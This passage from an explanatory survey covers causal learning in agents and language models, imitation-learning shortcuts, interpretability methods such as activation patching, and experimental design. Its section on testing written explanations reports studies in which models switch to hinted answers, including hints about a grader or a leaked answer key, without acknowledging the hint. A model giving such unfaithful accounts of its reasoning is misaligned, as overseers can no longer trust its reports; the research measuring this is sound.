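The recovered model predicts what follows each of the agent's own actions, so it contains some causal information. It need not contain the causal relations among the variables that make up a state. For example, an agent that can only press buttons that change a lamp's supply voltage could learn exactly how each button changes the brightness and the sensor's reading without learning whether the lamp affects the sensor. This knowledge is enough to pursue any goal with those buttons, but not to predict the reading after someone covers the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting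 to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their theorem does not cover agents that see only part of the state, and it does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

An agent whose training data lack the causal facts it needs may be able to gather them later. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent can learn how to do this only from recordings of someone else's experiments.

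In the main test, each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and recorded what happened. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A network learned to copy the expert's actions. In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or indirectly. In the test episodes, D was on the strongest path to E, so the network had to use its own experiments to discover a link it had never seen.

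The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than four simpler strategies did, two of which used only correlations. It also learned to choose its experiments. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, it tested only those five, even for combinations of variables that were not in its training data.

This depended on both interventions and varied training. Networks that could only observe the variables, or that skipped the first phase, did much worse. The main training data contained 1,277 causal graphs. A network trained on 428 still handled some new graphs, but one trained on 195 did poorly.

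These results are compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. The recordings contained interventional data, because the expert had set the variables, and the network learned about each new graph through its own interventions. Training on the recordings gave the network a method for finding causes that it could apply to graphs it had not seen.

### When more information makes driving worse

Lampinen and colleagues' expert demonstrated how to find things out, but in most imitation learning the expert only performs a task, and a policy learns to predict the expert's actions from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can fail, using the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is a strong predictor of braking, because a driver who is already braking usually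 continues. But a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never start braking. A policy trained with the dashboard covered drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

The previous action is a confounder here because it turned on the light and also makes the next action more likely to be braking. The confounding matters little for predicting the expert's actions, but once the policy drives the car, its own actions control the light.

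de Haan and colleagues tested this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs. In the game Pong, they drew it as a small number on the screen. Policies with this extra information predicted the expert more accurately but scored fewer points when they played. Another team had found the same pattern in the driving game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove only about half as far and needed correcting more than twice as often.

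Their solution is to train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset contains the real causes of the expert's actions. The learner can act on different subsets and compare the rewards. It can also ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods obtain new data by intervening. The second needed far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard technique in which the expert labels the situations the policy gets into.

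This becomes hard with camera images. The robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) uses an image encoder that produces 153,600 numbers, which have far too many subsets to try them all. The policy learns which parts of its observations to use, and it outperformed the same design without that step.

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributes them to covariate shift, in which the policy's mistakes lead it into situations unlike its training data. The two explanations overlap, since relying on the brake light does no harm until the situations change. The same paper describes related failures, such as driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot policies that follow the camera angle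 and ignore the instruction. It calls the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and finds that each failure has needed its own remedy or expensive help from an expert.

The brake-light example is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem. The policy performs well on the expert's recordings but has high regret on the road, so the theorem doesn't imply that it learned the causes of braking.

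### Actions treated as evidence

A policy can use the right inputs and still draw the wrong conclusion from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert knew, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

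Now the model acts on its own. It copies the expert by choosing a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize:

P(prize | A = 1) = 1

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1/2

where A is the box opened. The second line is correct, because a random choice reveals nothing about where the prize is. The first line is right only for an expert whose knowledge influenced the choice. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. If the box turns out to contain the frog, the deluded model has seen something it considered impossible. A model that treats its choice as an intervention concludes that the prize is in box 2.

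The same can happen in text. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu, but a language model might write this as a guess and then treat it as evidence about the menu in the next sentence.

The problem disappears if the model can see everything relevant that the expert knew, and it may be minor if the observations are rich enough to reveal the task. Otherwise, the model has to update its beliefs on the results of its actions but not on the actions themselves, which requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box caused the prize to be inside, the model would be correct to predict with certainty that it will find the prize there. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its actions correctly if an expert corrects them during training, but recordings alone are generally not enough.

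In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a network could learn from recordings alone because the expert it copied did not act on information hidden from the network. The expert chose its experiments without using the causal graph, and it learned what it needed from them before it had to pursue the goal.

### Causal knowledge from text

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data, whatever the property, stays on the first level of the ladder of causation. In 2023, Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". On their view, a model can repeat the fact that smoking causes cancer just as it can repeat any other fact in its training text. It has learned a correlation between causes in the world and people's descriptions of them, so we shouldn't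 expect it to work out new causal relations.

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passively acquired data can still be interventional, as when someone reads the results of an experiment in a paper. The internet contains many reports of experiments, often with explanations of the results. These include descriptions of how programmers found a bug by changing one thing at a time.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, played a game in which colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The model was not told which feature mattered, but could change an object's features to find out. It first saw four example games in which the relevant feature was always one of two, and then played games in which it was the third. It could solve these only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence that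 the model was not merely repeating its examples, though the game was small and the examples demonstrated the right experiments.

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) argues on philosophical grounds that ordinary training already resembles experimentation. A language model is trained on huge numbers of passages that are alike in some ways and different in others, and it learns which differences change the next word. Pietsch compares this with the method of difference, which philosophers such as John Stuart Mill used to identify causes by varying one circumstance at a time.

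The comparison is weaker than it first appears because nobody varied the words independently. If medical records mention intensive care more often alongside asthma, a model can learn that difference exactly and still repeat the pneumonia rule's mistake. Pietsch's claim is about structure in text, which he thinks reflects the world if the training texts are adequately chosen. An experimenter would set the variables to find out whether they are.

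Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recall from reasoning. They wrote questions about causes and effects in news articles published after January 2024, later than the training data of the four models they tested. All four did much worse than on older benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus, the best of them, got less than 70% right on the harder version, and Llama 2 7B got about half right.

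Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall causal knowledge from training. But the new questions also differed from the old ones in other ways, such as including deliberately misleading answers, so the drop in scores may not be due to unfamiliar material alone. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Knowledge of populations

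Causal assumptions alone don't determine effects, so Plečko and colleagues tested whether language models can also reproduce the observational distribution, the first level of the ladder. Their benchmark has 169 tasks built from ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. A typical question is how likely it is that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 means they are no better than an uninformed guess.

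When the researchers calculated probabilities from the models' choices between answers such as yes and no, the best open model averaged 22 on the simpler tasks and 17 on those that specified several characteristics of a person. Asking for the probability directly raised these scores to 41 and 33. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the newest models tested, did better than the open ones on a subset of 63 tasks. But giving the overall average for everyone would have scored 46 on that subset, and Plečko and colleagues note that every model would score near zero if measured from this baseline. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

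This is good evidence that these models lacked detailed statistical knowledge, but weaker evidence about their causal knowledge. A doctor may know from trials that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how many 45-year-olds have high blood pressure. Detailed population figures matter more for calculating the size of an effect from observational data, as in back-door adjustment, but there the analyst can give the model the data instead of relying on its memory.

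### When interventional data teach causal direction

If training text contains both observations and interventions, a model also has to rely on the right kind of evidence. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) studied this with small transformers trained from scratch on simulated causal systems. In the 50 test systems, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X increased Y. Each model received a few records from a system and had to predict Y after someone set X.

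Xun first gave models only observational records as input and varied the share of training questions about interventions from none to all. Raising the share did not help the models predict the direction of the effect. Their predicted effects became larger but kept the wrong sign.

The kind of record in the input made a much bigger difference. Xun trained three models on interventional questions only, each with a different kind of record:

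| Records in the input | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Chance variation in the records would produce about as many reversals as the four in the last row. The first row is also unsurprising because the confounder is hidden. The middle row matters most because those inputs included interventions on X that indicated the correct direction, yet the model often followed the correlation instead.

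The model with mixed records had learned how to use interventions. When Xun deleted the observational records from its input, without retraining, it got the direction right in seven of nine systems. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observational ones did not help. Xun suggests that learning to follow the correlation was sensible, because most pairs of variables in the training systems had no confounder. The problem persisted in larger models with 0.93 billion parameters, which reversed the effect in 14 of 44 systems with mixed records, compared with 3 of 50 with interventional records only.

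Even the model with only interventional records had learned the shortcut of predicting that Y would increase. Raising X increased Y in every system Xun had built to train it. On problems adapted from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, it predicted an increase in 24 of 27 cases where the true effect was a decrease. After Xun retrained it on systems with effects in both directions, it could identify the direction of the effect in new systems of the same kind, but it was still biased towards predicting an increase on the CLadder problems.

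## Experiments on the learned decision-maker

A driving policy that brakes because of a dashboard light and one that brakes for pedestrians can behave identically in recordings. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the light or the pedestrians and see whether the car still brakes. Such experiments are relatively easy when the decision-maker is a program, because researchers can set its inputs and internal values and rerun it from the same starting point.

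### Which agent is the leader?

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, describes two simulated agents in a corridor, one red and one blue. Both step left or right at the same time. One agent, the leader, picks its direction at random, and the other copies it with occasional errors. An analyst wants to know which agent is the leader.

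The published results imply that the follower matches the leader about 89% of the time, although the published description, in which the follower moves at random 10% of the time, would give 95%. Whichever agent leads, both step left 44.5% of the time, both step right 44.5% of the time, and they step in opposite directions 11% of the time. Both hypotheses about who leads predict the same records, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 however long the analyst watches.

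Now the analyst forces red to step left. If red leads, blue copies it and steps left with probability 0.89. If blue leads, it ignores red and steps left with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds,

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue steps left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue steps right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823. If the analyst forces red's move once and blue goes the same way, that is only weak evidence that blue follows red, since a leading blue would match red half the time by chance. But if blue matched red on all of ten forced moves, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 0.3%.

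The calculation assumes that one of the two agents leads. If both were copying a hidden signal, forcing red would not affect blue, but the same would be true if blue were the leader. To distinguish these cases, the analyst would have to force blue as well and see whether red followed.

### Equal success for different reasons

Two of the report's other cases involve agents that succeed equally often for different reasons. In the first, an agent looks for a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze, and the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicates the correct end. Two agents found the pill at least 98% of the time. When the experimenters varied the pill's position independently of the floor, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time, but the other found it only about half the time because it had learned to follow the floor.

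In the second case, a cue at the start of a corridor shows which end holds the reward, and the agent can see only one tile around itself, so it seems to need a memory. Two agents were trained, one with an internal memory and one without, and both chose correctly at least 97% of the time. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. The agent with a memory chose correctly 99.6% of the time after the push. The agent without one had been keeping track of the cue by walking along one wall, and after the push it chose correctly 11% of the time with one cue and less than 1% with the other.

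A simulator can also answer counterfactual questions, which no trial on patients can settle. An analyst can rewind to the moment before a decision, change one thing, and replay the rest with the same random numbers. Without a simulator, the analyst has to rely on assumptions about similar agents. In another of the report's cases, an agent of unknown type picks up a red reward in a room whose left gate is open. Déletang and colleagues calculate a 99.2% probability that it would also have picked up the red reward if the right gate had been open, but they have to assume it is one of two known types.

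### A book, a shelf and a white background

Real robots can learn similar shortcuts. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pull a book from a shelf by copying human demonstrations. The right motion, horizontal or vertical, depended on whether another book was stacked on top. The demonstrations included equal numbers of both motions, but most of the horizontal pulls happened in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and that book fell.

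CUPID estimates how the robot's success rate would change if each demonstration counted slightly more in training. It runs the robot 25 times, without retraining it, and calculates which demonstrations made the robot's actions more likely. A demonstration's score rises if those actions led to success and falls if they led to failure. The method identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful. After the researchers removed the lowest-ranked demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method, which looks for what distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book because the book was present in them.

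The background stayed white in all of these tests, so the intervention was on the training data. A more direct test would have kept the same books and changed the background. Without that test, the evidence that the robot relied on colour is its pattern of failures and its improvement after retraining. This evidence is fairly strong, although removing demonstrations also changed the training data in other ways.

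Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did change the scene in *What Matters, When?*. They trained a policy to pick up an object and place it in a container, which it did almost perfectly in uncluttered simulated scenes. When they added three other objects of the same colour as the target, it picked up the target only 39% of the time, though once it had the right object, it still lifted and placed it reliably. Adding two containers of the same shape as the correct one barely affected picking but cut successful placement to 34%. The robot could still perform the movements but often chose the wrong object or container. It seemed to choose objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by shape, though Chavan and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the items they used. On a physical arm, the same kind of policy succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without distractors and in none of 40 with them.

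They also built policies that receive a small picture of the target along with the camera image. In a test with cups, the robot chose the distractor in 0–1% of trials when given the target's picture, and in 35–91% when that picture was replaced with the distractor's. Since nothing else changed, the picture must have influenced the choice.

### Masking what a robot sees

When experimenters don't know which part of a scene to change, software can try many. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The method records the action the model outputs for the original images. It then blurs a random selection of image patches, reruns the model, and measures how much the action changed. After 100 such runs, each patch's score is the average change in the action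 when that patch was blurred.

Next, the method calculates what share of the most influential patches lie in irrelevant regions, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared this share with the model's success rate on 41 tasks, each repeated five times. The correlation was −0.77, so the model tended to fail more often on tasks where this share was higher.

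The patch scores come from interventions, but their link with success is a correlation across tasks. Some tasks were like those in training and others were completely new, and unfamiliarity could make the model fail and also make its actions sensitive to the background, even if the background did not cause the failures. The correlation of −0.77 is also the strongest of the five that Zhang and colleagues calculated using different cut-offs for "most influence".

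The method is also too slow to use while the robot is moving, since scoring one moment takes about five seconds and choosing an action takes 0.08 seconds. It needs a map of the irrelevant regions, which a simulator provides but a real camera does not. As with marginal SHAP, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so a large response to a blurred patch may be partly due to the blur itself.

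### Testing a written explanation

A language model can explain its own answer in words, and an experiment can check the explanation. The usual test adds a cue to a question. In one version, from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the model reads a real person's account of a dispute and judges whether the author was in the wrong. A second prompt adds only a sentence that begins "An expert thinks the author is not in the wrong". If the verdict changes, the added sentence probably caused the change, and an honest explanation should mention it.

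A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway, so experiments must compare its answer with the one it gives to the original prompt. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests commercial models on medical questions, therefore records how often a hint changes the answer separately from how often the model gives the hinted answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with no hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written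 reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 70% of cases overall, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
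| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how the researcher defines acknowledgement. A second procedure, which counted any reasoning that matched certain phrases and used other models to judge the rest, gave 97% for the professor hint instead of 54%. Models may often mention the professor and then write an argument that doesn't depend on the professor's opinion. The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 study, which may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% this time.

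In a rougher keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned a hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning, so the omission alone doesn't show that a model is hiding anything, although Young describes it as suppression. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

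The cue test checks whether an explanation leaves out a cause, but not whether the written reasoning affects the answer. *RFEval* (2026) tests this by inserting contrary reasoning and looking for a change in the model's later reasoning or its answer. A model could pass this test and fail the cue test if its reasoning determined its answer but never mentioned the professor cue that led to that reasoning. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) turns an explanation into a prediction by training a model to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed, and then removing the cue to check.

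Sometimes the model explains an answer it has already given. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told small language models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in fewer than 2% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%. The process that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or it may use the cue without naming it. The text would be the same either way, so telling these apart requires experiments inside the network.

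### Substituting one run's activations into another

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. The main experiment on them is activation patching, which copies some of them from one run into another. Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. If the second sentence begins with Juana instead, the right answer is Kristi. Activation patching then takes four steps:

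1. Run the first prompt and record how probable the model considers each name.
2. Run the second prompt and save the activations at one place, such as the output of the tenth layer at the last word.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities. If the model now prefers Kristi, the copied activations carried information that changes the answer.

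Researchers repeat this with many pairs of prompts and many places in the network. Step 3 is an intervention, do(h = h′), where h stands for the activations at the chosen place and h′ for the saved values.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch supports the claim that changing these activations in this way changes the output, on average, for prompts like those tested. A component can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary, so a successful patch does not establish the stronger claim researchers often make, that they have found *the* mechanism. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two internal signals is on. Switching on the first signal makes it refuse, but switching it off changes nothing if the second is also on. Adding the signal where it was absent and removing it where it was present helps to detect this. Even then, other components might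 produce the same behaviour.

Steering has a similar gap. Researchers add a fixed pattern to a model's activations, for example to make it more polite. If the model becomes more polite, the pattern can control politeness, but the model may not use that pattern to represent politeness when nobody is steering it.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this largely to unsettled terminology. Verbs such as "encodes" can suggest a causal role when the experiment has shown only a correlation.

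Patching also needs a control, because overwriting activations can disturb a network whatever the new values represent. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model chose its answer into the run in which it explained the answer, which shifted the measured output by 0.194. Copying activations from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from the overwriting itself. Without this second measurement, the first shift would have looked like evidence that the explanation used the cue. When all the prompts were the same length, the difference between the two cues was close to zero, though a small real effect remained possible.

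### Information a network contains but does not use

A probe that decodes a concept from a network's activations, like those that decode effects from forecasting models, shows that the information is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. Suppose the model that outputs x1 and ignores x2 keeps a copy of x2 in its first layer. In data where the two inputs always match, a probe on that copy predicts the output perfectly. But overwriting the copy doesn't change the output, because no later layer uses it.

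Eftekharizadeh found a real case much like this. In one model, a linear method could recover the expert's named option from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.94). But erasing that information from one place in the network had no measurable effect on the start of the explanation. The estimated effect was 0.0000 (95% interval from −0.003 to 0.003), on a scale where changing the cue itself counts as 1.

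In another model, with an R² of about 0.95, editing the activations did have an effect, and it was larger than that of a random edit of typical shape. But Eftekharizadeh also repeated the whole procedure with scrambled cue labels, so that the resulting edit could not represent the cue, and this reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the procedure. A comparison with random edits alone would not have shown this.

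A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but its real and scrambled edits differed in size, which makes the result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments have not established that the explanations use the cue. The experiments also cannot show that the explanations ignore it, because the edit affected a single position in one layer and the expert's opinion was still in the prompt, so the information could have reached the explanation by another route.

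In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) use internal measurements to generate hypotheses, which they then test by patching. They keep a model's written response fixed and measure how adding a suggestion to the prompt changes the probability of each next word. This avoids the common problem that two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance. They then train a small add-on to reproduce the change by editing activations. The places where its edits matter most become candidates for patching.

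### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the whole calculation. Causal abstraction is the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, a task might present two pairs of items, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, stores the result as L, and then compares L with whether the second pair matches.

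When both pairs in an input match, the algorithm answers yes. Replacing L with its value from an input whose first pair differs changes the answer to no. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by replacing the activations that supposedly hold L. If the network's answer also changes to no, the network and the algorithm agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which they agree. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%.

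The value of L may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher also has to find it. A standard method learns an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold L. The researcher swaps them between runs and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

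This gives the map a lot of freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested maps of different complexity. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached over 80% agreement on the four-item task in untrained networks with random weights. On a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, they reached 100% in language models with random weights.

They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that give the same answers, some map aligns the two. The main assumption is that each layer preserves all the information in the input. A sufficiently complex map can then compute from that information what the algorithm would do and set the activations so that the network does the same, in which case the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

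### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Simple mappings can have many explanations too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as computing logic functions such as AND or OR.

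They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for each in the network. For example, XOR can be calculated as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. By this standard, the network implements both algorithms, each in several places.

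As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few observations to rule out interpretations. Still, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

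### Making the claim specific enough to test

One reply is to restrict the alignment map, for example to linear maps, which are much less able to do the calculation themselves. When Sutter and colleagues did this with a language model of 410 million parameters, agreement rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training and approached 100% only at the end. But using only linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Agreement under linear maps also sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so the maps may still have done part of the calculation.

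Testing the map on unfamiliar cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked, apparently because it had learned particular names rather than how the model handles names in general.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state the exact quantity they are estimating, the kinds of intervention they allow, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, two accounts of a network may be equivalent under one set of interventions and distinguishable under another.

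A specific enough claim can be true even when many circuits fit the evidence. For example, a researcher might claim that copying a certain layer's activations between prompts of a given form changes the predicted name at least 90% of the time. That claim is either true or false of the network, and it holds under every account that correctly predicts the intervention's result. But the evidence doesn't support choosing one of the 85 XOR circuits and calling it the mechanism.

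Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough to predict and control the network. That seems right for prompts like those tested. Joshi and colleagues object that this success often doesn't carry over to other prompts. For instance, edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question. It matters which explanation is right if two of them fit every test so far but predict different results in the next case.

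### Causes of a decision and causes in the world

Proving that something causes a model's decision does not prove that it causes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose researchers had run every experiment in this section on the neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They might have shown that recording asthma lowers the predicted risk, found the activations responsible, and confirmed the result on new patients' records. These findings would be correct about the network, but asthma would still not protect anyone from pneumonia.

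Experiments on the predictor trained on the lamp's log also cannot show which of the two machines is on the bench, so someone has to turn up the lamp to find out.

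## How to test a causal hypothesis on a physical system

Raising the supply voltage, the obvious way to turn up the lamp, gives similar results whether or not the lamp affects the sensor. In the first lamp model, raising the voltage until the lamp is one unit brighter raises the sensor's reading by 2. In the rival model, where the lamp has no effect on the sensor, the reading rises by 1.67. The voltage is the hidden common cause of the lamp's brightness and the sensor's reading in both models, so the two rise together.

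A test that can tell the machines apart has six steps:

1. State rival hypotheses that fit the observations so far.
2. Find an intervention for which they predict different results, and write the predictions down.
3. Assign the settings at random.
4. Work out how many measurements the test needs.
5. Take the measurements and compare them with the predictions.
6. Check that the intervention affected only its target.

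### Predictions that differ

An engineer cannot rule out any of the four hypotheses below using only a log of lamp brightness and sensor readings. To test them, she can disconnect the lamp from its supply and power it from a separate current source, which lets her set the brightness. She can also force the sensor's output to a chosen value and watch the lamp.

| Hypothesis | Change in reading per unit of brightness set | Change in brightness per unit of reading forced |
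|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause affects both, and the lamp raises the reading | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden cause affects both, and the lamp has no effect | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden cause affects both, and the lamp lowers the reading | −1 | 0 |
| Sensor drives the lamp | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting the brightness distinguishes the two lamp machines because one predicts 1 and the other predicts 0. But if the reading does not change, the sensor might still be driving the lamp. She would have to force the sensor's output to find out.

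With three variables, the most informative one to set is sometimes the middle one. Suppose A and C correlate only through B. The logged data fit a chain A → B → C, a fork A ← B → C and a reversed chain A ← B ← C. Setting B changes only C in the chain, both A and C in the fork, and only A in the reversed chain. Eberhardt (2013) points out in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* that this one experiment distinguishes all three.

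Writing the predictions down before the experiment stops the experimenter from adjusting a hypothesis to fit the result. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an AI agent that picks the intervention on which its hypotheses disagree most and records their predictions before it runs the experiment.

An experiment can refute a causal graph more easily than it can confirm one. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) gives the example of a graph in which caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades. If changing caffeine intake changes grades while course load stays fixed, the graph is wrong. If grades don't change, caffeine might still affect them at another dose or course load. Similarly, a measured effect of 1 would rule out the rival lamp model, but it would not show that the rest of the first model is right.

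### Random settings and sample size

Suppose the engineer compares two brightness settings one unit apart. If she took all the low readings in the morning and all the high ones in the afternoon, any drift in the supply voltage would look like an effect of the lamp. If she strictly alternated the settings, the changes could coincide with a regular disturbance, such as a pump that runs every other minute. Taking the readings in random order protects against both problems, and against causes of the reading that she hasn't thought of.

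The number of readings depends on the size of the difference she wants to detect and on how much the readings vary. For a comparison of two averages, the number needed at each setting is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ² is the variance of the readings at a fixed setting and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, which wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

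In the log, the readings have a variance of 6. With d = 1, the formula gives 94.1, so she needs about 95 readings per setting. If she puts the two brightness settings two units apart, the predicted difference doubles and she needs only about 24. A wider contrast therefore saves time, provided the lamp and sensor still behave normally at both settings.

The variance of 6 is only an estimate for planning, because the readings may vary more or less once she controls the lamp. In the first lamp model, the variance falls to 2 because the supply no longer affects the sensor through the lamp, and 32 readings per setting would be enough. In the rival model, it stays at 6. If the lamp lowers the reading, the variance rises to 14, because the lamp's effect had been cancelling part of the hidden cause's effect in the log. She would then need 220 readings per setting. A short pilot run with the separate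 current source would give her a better estimate of the variance than the log.

The formula also assumes that the readings are independent. If the voltage drifts slowly, 95 readings taken within a few seconds share almost the same voltage and give her little more information than one reading would.

A result that is not statistically significant does not by itself support the rival model. With 95 readings per setting and a variance of 6, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.5 is compatible with both 0 and 1, so she would need more readings. An estimate of 0.1 is compatible with 0 but not with 1.

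### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward has developed an account of causation that explains why raising the supply voltage is the wrong experiment. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Most of the work is in defining an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y, which the lamp can illustrate:

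- I alone determines X. The separate current source has to replace the lamp's supply, not add to it.
- I affects Y only through X. The supply voltage fails this condition because it also disturbs the sensor. A drug trial fails it if being treated makes patients feel better regardless of the drug.
- Nothing that affects Y by another route also causes I. An engineer who turns up the lamp whenever she hears a pump start breaks this condition if the pump also disturbs the sensor.
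- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the path through X. If every high setting happened to fall in daylight, the daylight could raise the readings.

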